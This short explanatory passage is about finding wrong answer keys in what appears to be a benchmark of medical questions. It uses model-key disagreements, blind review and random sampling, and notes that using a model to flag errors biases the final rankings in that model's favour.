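Reviewers who checked the 1,900 disagreements would find 475 of the 500 wrong keys, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 95. In a real set the gain would be smaller, because models and keys can share errors. If the report leaves out an enlarged heart and the model misses it too, the model's answer matches the wrong key and the question isn't flagged. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the questions where the model and the key agree. If they found no wrong keys in 300 of these, the true error rate among them could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 100 of the 8,100.

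The reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the model and which from the key, or they may defer to one of them. Correcting a key that differs from a model's answer can only raise that model's score or leave it unchanged, while the model still gets credit for the 25 answers that matched wrong keys. A model used to flag errors therefore has an advantage over one that wasn't, so the fairest choice is to flag them with a group of models that won't appear in the final ranking.
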